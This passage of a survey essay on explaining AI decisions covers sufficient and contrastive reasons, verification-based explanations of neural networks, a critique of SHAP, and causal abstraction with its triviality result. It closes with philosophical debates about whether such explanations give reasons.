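where z is a random applicant and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If all eight applicants are equally likely, holding the income of (1,1,1) at 1 leaves four cases, and the agency accepts three of them. Income alone is therefore sufficient with probability 0.75. Rare inputs now count for little, though the answer depends on the chosen distribution, and assuming that all combinations are equally likely brings the impossible ones back in.

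The 2026 paper unifies the variants by treating each as the task of finding a smallest set S of features with v(S) ≥ δ. The function v can measure how reliably the features in S preserve the output, or how often changing them alters it. It can be local, covering one applicant, or global, averaging over all applicants. Because the variants share this form, one can ask which properties of v make the task easy.

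With local reasons, adding a feature can make a reason worse. For (1,0,1), the probability of acceptance is 0.75 given only the steady income, but adding the true fact that there is no guarantor lowers it to 0.5. One pass of deletion is therefore no longer enough, because the algorithm can stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, although two could be removed together. Finding even one minimal local reason is NP-hard for decision trees.

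Bassan and colleagues prove that averaging over applicants removes the problem. Their global score for a set of features S is how often the agency treats a random applicant and a second one who matches the first on S alike. With no features matched, this happens 53% of the time. Matching the guarantor raises it to 56%, even though fixing the guarantor lowered the score for (1,0,1), and matching the income raises it to 81%. Adding a feature never lowers the global score, so deletion works again. Deletion runs in polynomial time for trees with independent features, and for any model that is fast to run, even a neural network, when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Under an independence assumption, a greedy method also comes within a constant factor of the smallest global reason, while no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such factor in the local case unless P = NP.

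This is probably the most encouraging theoretical result for a common account of rules and networks, but it is more useful to an auditor asking which features generally drive the agency's decisions than to a refused tenant who wants the reason for their own refusal. The polynomial result for networks also covers only the records in the file, so it offers no guarantee about the next applicant.

### Nearby inputs, and how large a network can be

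For networks that classify images, researchers usually restrict the inputs by distance. A distance-restricted sufficient reason must guarantee the output only for inputs within some distance ε of the original. Izza and Marques-Silva give an example with three numerical features, where the class is 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3. For the input (1,1,1), the only unrestricted sufficient reason contains all three features, because a large enough x2 or x3 would change the class. If the changes to the three features total at most 1, x1 alone is sufficient.

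A contrastive reason within ε exists exactly when there is an adversarial example within ε, a small change to the input that makes the network change its answer. Tools that find adversarial examples, or prove that there are none, can therefore act as the solver in the deletion algorithm. The hitting-set duality also holds within ε.

However, if no change within ε alters the output, the empty set is a sufficient reason. If a network classifies an image as a 7 and that answer is stable throughout this range, the explanation would contain no pixels. Distance-restricted reasons explain why an answer is stable or fragile near a particular image, which is narrower than explaining why the network classified the image as a 7.

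*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows what happens when the verifier, a program that tries to prove that the answer cannot change, runs out of time. Its small example is a network trained on breast cancer data with nine input features, each of which may move by up to 0.6. The verifier succeeds for features 1 to 5 and 8, so the algorithm leaves them out of the explanation. It finds a change of answer for feature 6 and times out on features 7 and 9. The standard method keeps every feature it could not rule out, so the explanation is {6,7,9}, although 7 and 9 may be irrelevant.

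Their alternative labels feature 7 "unknown" and lets it vary in later calls. The verifier then finds that the answer can change when feature 8 or 9 varies. The new explanation, {6,7,8,9}, is larger, but it separates the three features shown to matter (6, 8 and 9) from feature 7, whose role is unsettled.

They report that exact minimal explanations are hard to compute beyond networks with tens of nonlinear units and small inputs. Their largest network has about 230,000 such units and 17 million parameters, and its original developers trained it to be easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard method took about seven hours per image on this network and never found a change of answer. The new method took just under two hours and found hundreds of pixels that mattered. These are averages over three images.

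Other groups have tried to reduce the number of calls, with mixed results. Izza and Marques-Silva test groups of pixels by binary search, which saves calls when the reason is small. On one network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the reasons averaged 186 pixels and binary search needed 1,235 calls, well over one per pixel. Running the tests in parallel took about 16 minutes per image on a larger network, where plain binary search had not finished within four hours. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports savings of 36 to 56% on three image collections from using a simplified version of the network and refining it as needed.

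Boumazouza and colleagues free pixels in groups instead of one by one. They compute an upper limit on how much each pixel could push the network towards another answer, and free a group when its combined limits are too small to change the network's answer. The guarantee is sound, but the limits can overestimate a pixel's influence, so the result can include pixels that an exact method would drop. The method produced the first approximate reasons of this type for a ResNet, a widely used deep architecture, on CIFAR-10.

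Progress here depends largely on the verifiers, since faster ones would directly speed up these explanations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual comparison, in which eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Still, 17 million parameters is tiny next to the billions or trillions in the largest current models, so for those models the definition mostly specifies what an explanation would be without providing one.

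Even a successfully computed explanation may not tell a person much. For the MNIST counterpart of the 17-million-parameter network, the standard explanations covered 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and De Palma and colleagues call one of them too coarse to be meaningful. They respond with the division into levels. In the same image, the pixels for which a change of answer is proven sketch how the digit could turn into another one. This is an improvement, but the viewer supplies that interpretation, and the proof does not cover it. The problem lies in the features, since "income and savings" is readable because each feature already has a meaning, which pixel 412 lacks. This is one motive for applying the definitions to a hybrid's concepts instead.

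### The dispute over Shapley values

Most practitioners use feature attribution, especially SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's scores can mislead even when computed exactly. Their simplest example is a model with two binary features, x1 and x2. If x1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of x2. If x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 is 0 and 1.5 when x2 is 1.

For the input (1,1) the output is 1. Holding x1 at 1 guarantees it, and no change to x2 alone can alter it. So {1} is the only minimal sufficient reason and the only minimal contrastive one, and x2 is irrelevant in the logical sense. SHAP, in the version that averages over all possible inputs, needs four averages:

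- With nothing held, the average output is 0.75.
- With x1 held at 1, it is 1.
- With x2 held at 1, it is 1.25.
- With both held, it is 1.

Adding x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and adding x1 after x2 lowers the average by 0.25. These changes cancel, so x1 scores 0 even though it settles the output. Adding x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it after x1 changes nothing, so x2 scores 0.25 despite being irrelevant.

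The arithmetic is correct, but what it proves is open to dispute. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output, here 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, among the features. A feature that raises the output when features are added in one order and lowers it in the other should arguably get a net share of zero. On that view, SHAP scores and sufficient reasons explain different things. This defence is less convincing given how people use the scores, which is to rank features by importance and ignore those near zero. Doing that here would mean discarding the only feature that mattered. João Marques-Silva, one of the critics, also helped develop the logical explanations that the paper presents as the rigorous alternative.

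The critics want to keep Shapley's method of division but use the logical definition to determine what it divides. In a simple version, a set of features has a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. For the letting agency's applicant (1,1,1), income scores 2/3 and the guarantor and savings score 1/6 each, which seems about right. The drawback is that every score now depends on the hard calls described above.

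### One language for many questions

Writing a separate algorithm for each kind of reason seems wasteful when there are so many kinds. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a query language in which users specify the explanation they want, much as they would query a database. Its basic objects are partly filled-in inputs such as (1,1,?). One predicate, AllPos, is true when every way of filling the gaps gives the output 1. For the agency's rule, AllPos is true for (1,1,?) but not for (1,?,?), which means that {1,2} is sufficient and {1} is not.

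An earlier language, FOIL, could express that one partial input extends another but could not compare how many features each specifies. Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL therefore cannot express "the smallest sufficient reason", even for decision trees. EXPLAINER adds this comparison. It also restricts how users can combine statements, so that any fixed query takes a fixed number of calls to a logic solver. This guarantee requires AllPos and its negative counterpart to be quick to check, which they are for trees and some logical circuits but not for neural networks in general.

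A set of features is not enough to answer a question that compares two people, such as "Why did the agency accept her and not me?" or the question about Mara and Omar in the hospital's ontology. Geibinger and colleagues answer such questions with three formulas, keeping their total length as small as possible. One formula describes what the two cases share, and the other two describe what is distinctive about each. In an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" would go into the shared formula, if it appeared at all. In propositional logic, this minimisation problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as finding the smallest sufficient reasons for a neural network's decision.

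EXPLAINER's vocabulary also makes it easy to see that the whole approach cannot distinguish models that compute the same function. Every query is about partial inputs and the outputs they lead to. Some queries would have different answers for the bank's rule list and network, because the two approve at different levels of repayment. But the agency's formula, neuron and decision tree agree on every applicant, so every query has the same answer for all three.

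For a tenant this is arguably an advantage, because the agency could replace its formula with the neuron and still owe her the same explanation. It is more of a problem for an engineer. Suppose an applicant has a steady income and savings, but the guarantor field is missing from the file. The reason {1,3} implies that this field is irrelevant, which is true of the function. But the decision tree starts by testing that field, so it cannot proceed.

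## Can a neural network be explained as running a symbolic program?

The letting agency's formula, neuron and decision tree differ only in the steps between input and output. A rule list records those steps in its trace, while a network's steps are a long series of multiplications and additions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, therefore look for a short program whose steps match something in the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of what should count as a match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to answer an old question from the philosophy of mind about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation.

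### A program as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which computes its value from the values of other variables. Most things that people call programs fit this description. The main example in the paper is a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three equality gates:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
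- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

The output C is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not managed it. Some researchers have argued that the task requires a mind that works with symbols.

On the input (1,1,1,0), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If we set B2 to 1 on this input, C becomes 1, even though A3 and A4 still differ.

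Interventions matter because different circuits can have the same outputs. Suppose a rival circuit compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then checks whether the two results agree. Both circuits output 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even, so their outputs match on all 16 input combinations. Their sufficient reasons are also the same: flipping any one input flips the answer, so the only sufficient reason is always the full set of four inputs. The circuits differ only in their intermediate variables. On (1,1,0,0), for example, both comparisons find a match in the original circuit, and neither does in the rival.

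### A network that matches the circuit

The network in the example has four inputs, X1 to X4, two layers of four hidden units, and one output, Y. Every unit after the inputs is a ReLU unit, so it replaces negative results with zero. The first hidden layer computes:

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
- H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4)
- H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)

If X1 and X2 match, H1 and H2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. The sum p = H1 + H2 is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and q = H3 + H4 does the same for the other pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit weights these four values by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

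Y = ReLU( |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) )

An output of 0 means "true", and anything above 0 means "false".

| Pairs | p | q | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| Neither matches | 1 | 1 | 0 | True |
| Only the second matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Only the first matches | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | False |

The minus signs on the last two weights are necessary. With +0.99 instead, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "false".

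To compare the network with the circuit, we need a translation between them. Each X corresponds to the A with the same number. H1 and H2 together correspond to B1, which we read as 1 when H1 and H2 are equal. H3 and H4 correspond to B2 in the same way. Y corresponds to C, which we read as 1 when Y is 0. The translation ignores the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if this translation still works after interventions. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

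τ( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) )

where L is the network, H is the circuit, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the circuit, and τ translates the network's values into the circuit's. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the circuit. When each circuit variable has its own separate group of units, as here, they call the relation a constructive abstraction.

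### Swapping values between inputs

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but gives part of it the values that part would have on a source input. For example, the base input could be (1,1,0,0) and the source input (1,0,0,0).

1. Run the network on the base. All four units in the first layer are 0, and the output is 0, or "true".
2. Run it on the source and record H1 = 1 and H2 = 0.
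3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite H1 and H2 with the recorded values. The second layer is now 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "false".

The circuit predicts this. B1 is 0 on the source, and if we put that value into the base run, where B2 is 1, C becomes 0. The prediction also holds for every other base and source, because H1 and H2 affect the output only through their sum, which is always 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. With 16 inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for each of B1 and B2, so a computer can check them all.

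The inserted values must come from a real input. Suppose someone sets both H1 and H2 to 1 on the same base. The units are equal, which translates to a match, so the circuit predicts "true". But p is now 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network's answer is "false". No input of 0s and 1s produces those hidden values. Geiger and colleagues note that constructive abstraction concerns only interventions that stay within what the network does on actual inputs, so the circuit explains the network's normal operation but not necessarily its behavior in artificial states.

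The hidden values also rule out the rival circuit. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) produce identical hidden values, all 0, although A1 equals A3 only in the first. No group of hidden units can therefore stand for "A1 equals A3". Whether this network compares A1 with A2 or with A3 has a definite answer, but its outputs alone could not have revealed it.

In larger networks, interchange interventions are often called activation patching. Researchers use them to find the circuit, or small set of components, that carries out a particular task. In 2023, Kevin Wang and co-authors published a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to predict who receives something in a sentence. Nobody can test every pair of inputs in such a model, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed program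 predicts. When there are two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### Finding variables spread across many units

The example works neatly because someone chose the weights by hand. Training usually spreads a variable over many units, and each unit helps store several variables.

Suppose two units store two yes-or-no facts, b1 and b2, as H1 = b1 − b2 and H2 = b1 + b2. Suppose also that both facts are 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, so the units (H1, H2) are (0,0) on the base and (0,2) on the source. Transferring only b1 should produce the state for b1 = 1 and b2 = 0, which is (1,1). Copying H1 from the source changes nothing, and copying H2 transfers both facts. But b1 = (H1 + H2)/2 and b2 = (H2 − H1)/2, so we can convert the units' values to these coordinates, replace b1 with its source value, keep b2 and convert back to get (1,1). The new coordinates are the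 original axes rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled.

Distributed alignment search looks for such coordinates automatically. The researcher first proposes a program, picks a layer, and decides how many coordinates each of the program's variables will get. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and use the current map to convert both sets of hidden values to new coordinates.
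2. Copy one variable's coordinates from the source to the base, convert back, and let the network finish its computation.
3. Compare the output with what the program gives after the same swap, and adjust the map to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The original method allows only rotations and similar linear maps, and a final round of new swaps measures the interchange-intervention accuracy. The search tests only whether swapping the chosen coordinates has the same effect on the network's output as swapping B1 has on the circuit's, so it doesn't directly test whether those coordinates represent "the first pair matches".

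In networks trained on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues could not find the three-gate circuit by searching over groups of individual units, but they found it by rotating a hidden layer. This matters for the old argument about symbols because ordinary training, with no comparisons built into the network, had produced something very close to the program psychologists had proposed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units, and each of the four objects was a list of four numbers. It solved the task more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the three-gate program fitted the early layers better than the third, where accuracy fell substantially. The network may compare the objects within each pair early on and have mostly merged the two results by the third layer.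 The researchers also tested a program that carries a copy of the first object forward and does all the comparing at the end. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% in every layer, so the method can reject a program that gives the right answers.

### The triviality result

Sutter and colleagues then ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that, under five assumptions, every program for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The assumptions are roughly these:

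1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as strings of text do.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden values, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the hidden values leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

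The proof depends especially on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different pattern of hidden values, the pattern identifies the input. An unrestricted map can then use a lookup table to convert each pattern into the value the program's variable would have, and put that value on its own coordinate. The spare unit keeps the rest of the information. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into hidden values, and it can be defined to return values that lead to whatever output the program predicts. The map therefore carries out the program's computation, while the network supplies a distinct pattern for each input and a way to reach each output.

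"Every program" here means every program that gives the right answers, so the theorem does not imply that a network for comparing shapes also plays chess. But if a network solves the equality task and keeps all inputs distinct, the rival circuit fits it as perfectly as the original one. The theorem does not apply to the hand-built network, which gives (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) the same hidden values. Real networks probably do keep their inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do so with probability 1 when their weights are random.

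Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how a translation can go too far. A different circuit has two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether A1 equals A2, but nothing else uses it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2. If we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2, then B2 is 1 exactly when A3 equals A4, and the circuit in these new variables is identical to the three-gate one. But setting B1 to 0 requires both fixing D1 at 0 and rewiring D2 so that it outputs 1 when A3 and A4 differ. Under an unrestricted definition of causal abstraction, this circuit was running the three-gate program all along, though most people would deny that of a circuit with an unused comparison.

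The theorem revives an old objection to the idea that minds are computers. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states is good enough, then practically any object runs practically any program. In a standard reply, David Chalmers required the mapping to preserve causes and effects. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, and the theorem shows that it is not enough by itself.

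### Perfect scores on random networks

A theorem about lookup tables might not matter if no search could find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the linear maps with reversible neural networks and ran the search again. On the trained equality network, the three-gate program now fitted almost perfectly in every layer, including the third, where the fit had dropped before. On untrained networks with random weights, accuracy still exceeded 80%.

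They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the kind of sentence that Wang and co-authors studied. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed program records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a complex enough map, the program reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.

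A model with random weights cannot work out who received the mango, so this program cannot explain its behaviour. The map must have learned the task from its roughly one million training swaps. The experiments therefore show that a high score is not enough to establish that a network runs a program, at least when the map is powerful. The theorem assumes that the network already solves the task, but the experiments found high scores even for a network that cannot.

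These results do not show that every program fits in practice. The program that copies the first object stayed near 50% even with the reversible networks. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on its training data. They attribute this to the map being too small to memorise what the theorem requires. The search also failed on one of five further versions of the largest Pythia model, possibly because they had not tuned it enough.

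In the main language experiment, the same names appeared in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the reversible network no longer worked on the random model. It still scored perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. The earlier perfect score on the random model seems to have depended on using the same names in training and testing, whereas the trained model contained something that also worked for new names.

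### Restricting the maps

One reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, and good evidence shows that this helps. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on a task that two different programs can solve. Suppose a, b and c are each true when a particular pair of objects matches. The first program computes "a and b" and "b and c", then joins the results with "or". The second computes "a or c", then joins the result to b with "and". During training, Sutter and colleagues forced some networks to store the first program's intermediate values in fixed units of the second layer, and others to store the second program's, so they knew the correct explanation in advance.

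With linear maps, the program built into the network scored almost perfectly in that layer. The other program scored about 75% in networks trained on the first program and about 65% in networks trained on the second. With reversible networks, which are more powerful maps, both programs appeared to fit almost equally well, so the method failed to identify the built-in one. This is probably the most useful experiment in the paper because it tests the method against a known answer, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network.

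The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify without assuming that networks store information linearly. A common argument is that later layers begin by adding up weighted values, so they can easily use information stored along a straight line. Many studies have found variables stored this way in language models, including sentiment and the state of a board game. But some small recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length, and no linear map separates the two. Other researchers have found that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Sutter and colleagues count these as non-linear, while Geiger and colleagues still count features that need several dimensions as linear. Geiger and colleagues also know of no causal variable in a large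 pretrained language model that needs a non-linear map.

A search limited to linear maps will miss any non-linear variables, but one that allows non-linear maps may find programs that the network is not running. Sutter and colleagues' paper takes its title from this dilemma and offers no general rule for how much complexity to allow. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. A similar dispute arose earlier over probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's hidden values. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or penalising its complexity, but they never agreed on a standard.

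### Demanding predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements a program if some translation connects the two. The translation gives experimenters a kind of control, because they can use it to work out exactly what to change in the network to get the effect the program predicts. But Geiger and colleagues argue that such a claim can be true without explaining much. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training, rather than just understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

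Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and with smiling or frowning faces. If the child does this by using the three-gate program, they should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. The program stays the same, and only the way objects are turned into its inputs changes. If the child failed, that would show that crediting them with the program overstated their ability.

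Language models can be tested in the same way. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier work that asked a model whether a price lies between two numbers. A program found with prices in one currency should also predict what the model does with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They also discuss a 2025 study by Jing Huang and co-authors, which reports that variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task, including versions where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the models were right when they had matched the new input to a program they already used.

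The Pythia experiment with new names supports this reply, because it exposed the random model. But the test has to use inputs that differ in kind from those used to find the map. Fresh examples of the same kind are evidently not enough, because in the experiment with two programs, the powerful maps made both programs look right even on swaps that the search had not seen. It is also hard to say in advance how different the inputs should be, especially for a vaguely defined task such as summarising a text.

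Geiger and colleagues stress how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem proves exist, and mention that even reversible neural networks could not learn them. The experiments support this for the program that copies the first object. But for the three-gate program and the sentence task, the same kind of map reached high scores on networks with random weights. The difficulty of finding such maps therefore offers some protection against false explanations, but nobody can rely on it for a particular program without trying to find one.

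Requiring an explanation to predict new cases also helps when a program matches a network imperfectly, as most do. Suppose a trained network follows the three-gate circuit except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A circuit with that exception written in would match the network perfectly. The plain circuit is wrong in one case, but it is simpler, may predict more new cases correctly, and lets us call the exception a mistake. On this view, a program with 98% accuracy can be a better explanation than one with 100%. How many exceptions the simpler program can have before it stops describing the network is a matter of judgement.

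### More than one correct program

Even when the maps are sensible and the predictions succeed, more than one program may fit the network. In a 2025 paper cited by Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and co-authors found that several programs can match one network and that one program can match different parts of the same network.

Some of this is harmless. For example, a shorter program could compute whether the first pair matches and then do everything else in one step. If the three-gate circuit describes a network, so does this program, because it only leaves out B2. The two describe the same process at different levels of detail.

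The programs "a and b, or b and c" and "b, and a or c" are harder to reconcile because they have different intermediate steps. Anyone correcting the network needs to know whether it uses the value "a or c", because a repair aimed at a value it never computes may do nothing or may break something else. Even a swap that changes the output as predicted can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors, including Geiger, showed in 2024 that changing a set of coordinates can work by activating a parallel pathway instead of the variable the researcher had in mind. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors, again including Geiger, replied that such cases may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on the definition of causation used.

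A rule list does not usually raise this problem, because its trace lists the rules that ran. For a trained network, the program is a hypothesis, and its support depends on the permitted maps and the range of inputs tested. The method Sutter and colleagues used to create their known answers suggests another option, choosing the program first and training the network to store the program's variables in particular units. The explanation no longer depends on a search, but someone must still check that the network uses those units as intended on inputs outside its training data.

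## Does a common account leave out what matters about reasons, causes or audiences?

Sufficient reasons and causal abstraction apply to both rule lists and networks, but critics argue that definitions this general must leave something out. A description of causes does not justify a conclusion the way a proof may. A symbolic description of a network may be only roughly true. Whether something explains a decision may also depend on who is asking.

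### Reasons and causes

Suppose someone believes that the road outside is wet. A neuroscientist could describe the brain events that produced the belief, but that would not show whether the belief is right. The fact that it has been raining for an hour would be a reason to believe it. Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that when we call a state knowledge, we place it among reasons, where people justify what they claim, rather than describing it as a neuroscientist would.

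The trace from the bank's first system, "repayments exceed 40% of income, so refuse", reads like a reason, while the network's sum of −0.2 reads like a cause.

But running the rule list is a causal process too. The program compares two stored numbers, and the result determines which instruction the processor carries out next. If someone changed the stored 900 to 700, the program would approve the loan.

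A valid derivation also does not by itself justify a decision. If the bank added a rule refusing anyone whose surname begins with M, its refusal of Ms Moreau would follow logically but be unjustified. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was good medicine, but the program did not contain the reason for it. So an engineer can trace causes in both symbolic and neural systems, but neither kind of system contains its own justification.

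One remaining difference is that the steps of a trace are claims people can dispute. An auditor could compare the 40% limit with figures on who defaults, but could not check the network's 1.5 in the same way, because that number is not a claim on its own. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of language and AI, discusses a woman called Lucie whom a system classes as high risk. She is entitled to a justification of that claim, which makes sense only if the system's output means something. The book holds that looking at the internal architecture of people or machines does not reveal such meaning. If that is right, "Lucie is high risk" can need justifying even when the individual weights behind it mean nothing.

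The word "reason" is ambiguous. *Making AI Intelligible* lists three kinds of reason, which a loan refusal can illustrate. The applicant's debts are too high, which is a normative reason to refuse because it actually supports refusing. The loan officer never looks at the debts and refuses in the mistaken belief that the applicant missed a payment. That belief gives the officer's motivating reason. If poor sleep also made the officer short-tempered, that is an explanatory reason, since it helps explain the refusal without supporting it.

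Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that current methods do not reveal a network's motivating reasons, because the network has none. On one family of philosophical views, a motivating reason is a state that helps produce a decision and involves an attitude about what favours that decision. It is unclear how a network's internal states could amount to such an attitude. On the other, giving someone's reasons shows what made the decision seem good from their own perspective, which assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff concludes that the methods give something closer to causal explanations, and that calling these "reasons" could lead users to rely on them too much.

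Graff is replying partly to Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, who examine how AI systems might give reason explanations when a person makes the final decision and disagrees with the system. Such explanations are appealing because a doctor in that position wants to know whether the system detected something she missed in a scan. But a causal explanation could also show her this if it identified the right feature.

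If Graff's argument works against networks, it seems to work against rule lists too. The concern about bad debts behind a 40% limit belongs to the people who wrote the limit, not to the program, so the trace gives their reasons secondhand. This arguably gives the trace an advantage over the network's arithmetic, but the advantage comes from those people rather than from the use of logic.

Researchers also disagree about whether people should demand more explanation from machines than from one another. Some point out that human decisions are opaque too, and that a short statement of reasons usually satisfies us. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people who state a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards, which helps make their later decisions predictable. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network's decision doesn't constrain the network's later decisions in this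 way. A rule list gives people a better basis for prediction, because the rule in the trace is the one the program will apply to the next applicant.

### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, question the division from the other side, by treating each neuron as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others. They first choose a set of possible situations, such as labelled images, and record the neuron's activation in each. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. Starting from a prior probability for every situation, they multiply each probability by e raised to the neuron's activation there, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is

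D = ½ log( [b′(A) / b′(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] )

where b is the prior probability and b′ the updated one.

Suppose two of four equally likely borrowers later default, and a neuron outputs 1 for the defaulters and 0 for the others. The odds of default rise from 1 to e (about 2.72), so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The strength is half the natural logarithm of e, which is 0.5. To treat several neurons as one reason, Hornischer and Leitgeb add up their activations in each situation and repeat the calculation.

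Hornischer and Leitgeb tried the method on LeNet, an early image-recognition network, using 1,024 handwritten digits from MNIST that the network had not seen in training. Neurons in the early layers supported "this is a 3" only weakly or not at all, while later layers contained stronger reasons for and against it. To check whether the measured strengths reflected how the network works, they took images of a given digit and found the 20 neurons in one hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They set each neuron to its average activation minus three times its current activation. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer.

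That test is fairly easy to pass, since many large disturbances could make a network give a wrong answer. A harder test used the 20 neurons that most strongly supported a digit to try to make the network classify images of other digits as that digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits and less often for 3, 4 and 9.

So an account can describe a network in terms of reasons and still be tested causally. But these reasons are evidence, and their strength depends on the chosen situations. In Platzer's example, every training photograph of rain showed a night scene. If the chosen situations are similar photographs, a neuron that responds to darkness will count strongly in favour of rain. Darkness would be good evidence of rain in those photographs, but it would not justify the network's answer on a dry night.

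### Rules that are only roughly true

Smolensky raised a different objection in a 1988 article, arguing that symbolic descriptions of a network are only approximately true. He compared them to Newtonian mechanics, which works well for everyday objects even though the underlying physics is different.

For example, "refuse when repayments exceed 40% of income" describes the bank's small network fairly well. But the network's actual limit for applicants with no missed payments is 43.75%, so the description is wrong about those who fall between the two figures. And while the rule list refuses automatically over missed payments, the network lowers the limit on monthly repayments by 375 for each one. An exact rule can capture all this for a network this small, but for a network with billions of weights, such a rule would probably be no easier to read than the weights.

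Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took nearly the opposite view in an influential article published the same year. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbolic systems have this property by construction, since they build both sentences from the same parts, but the neural networks of the time did not. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not viable models of the mind. A network could still implement a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program, but the program would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the program is physically carried out.

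The two views disagree about the applicant whose repayments are 42% of income. If the network implements the 40% rule, approving this applicant is a malfunction, and the network needs repair. If Smolensky is right, the rule only approximates what the network does, so nothing has gone wrong in the network and the explanation should be corrected instead. Anyone who uses a rule to explain a network has to decide which of these they mean.

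Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks have weakened the case for symbols inside the mind, because networks not built to process symbols now produce behaviour that used to count as evidence of symbolic processing. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. Small networks trained by meta-learning, which means practising on many short learning problems, can infer and combine rules, and they reproduce the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. A misspelling or a capital letter can still change a language model's answer, but people do not apply rules perfectly either.

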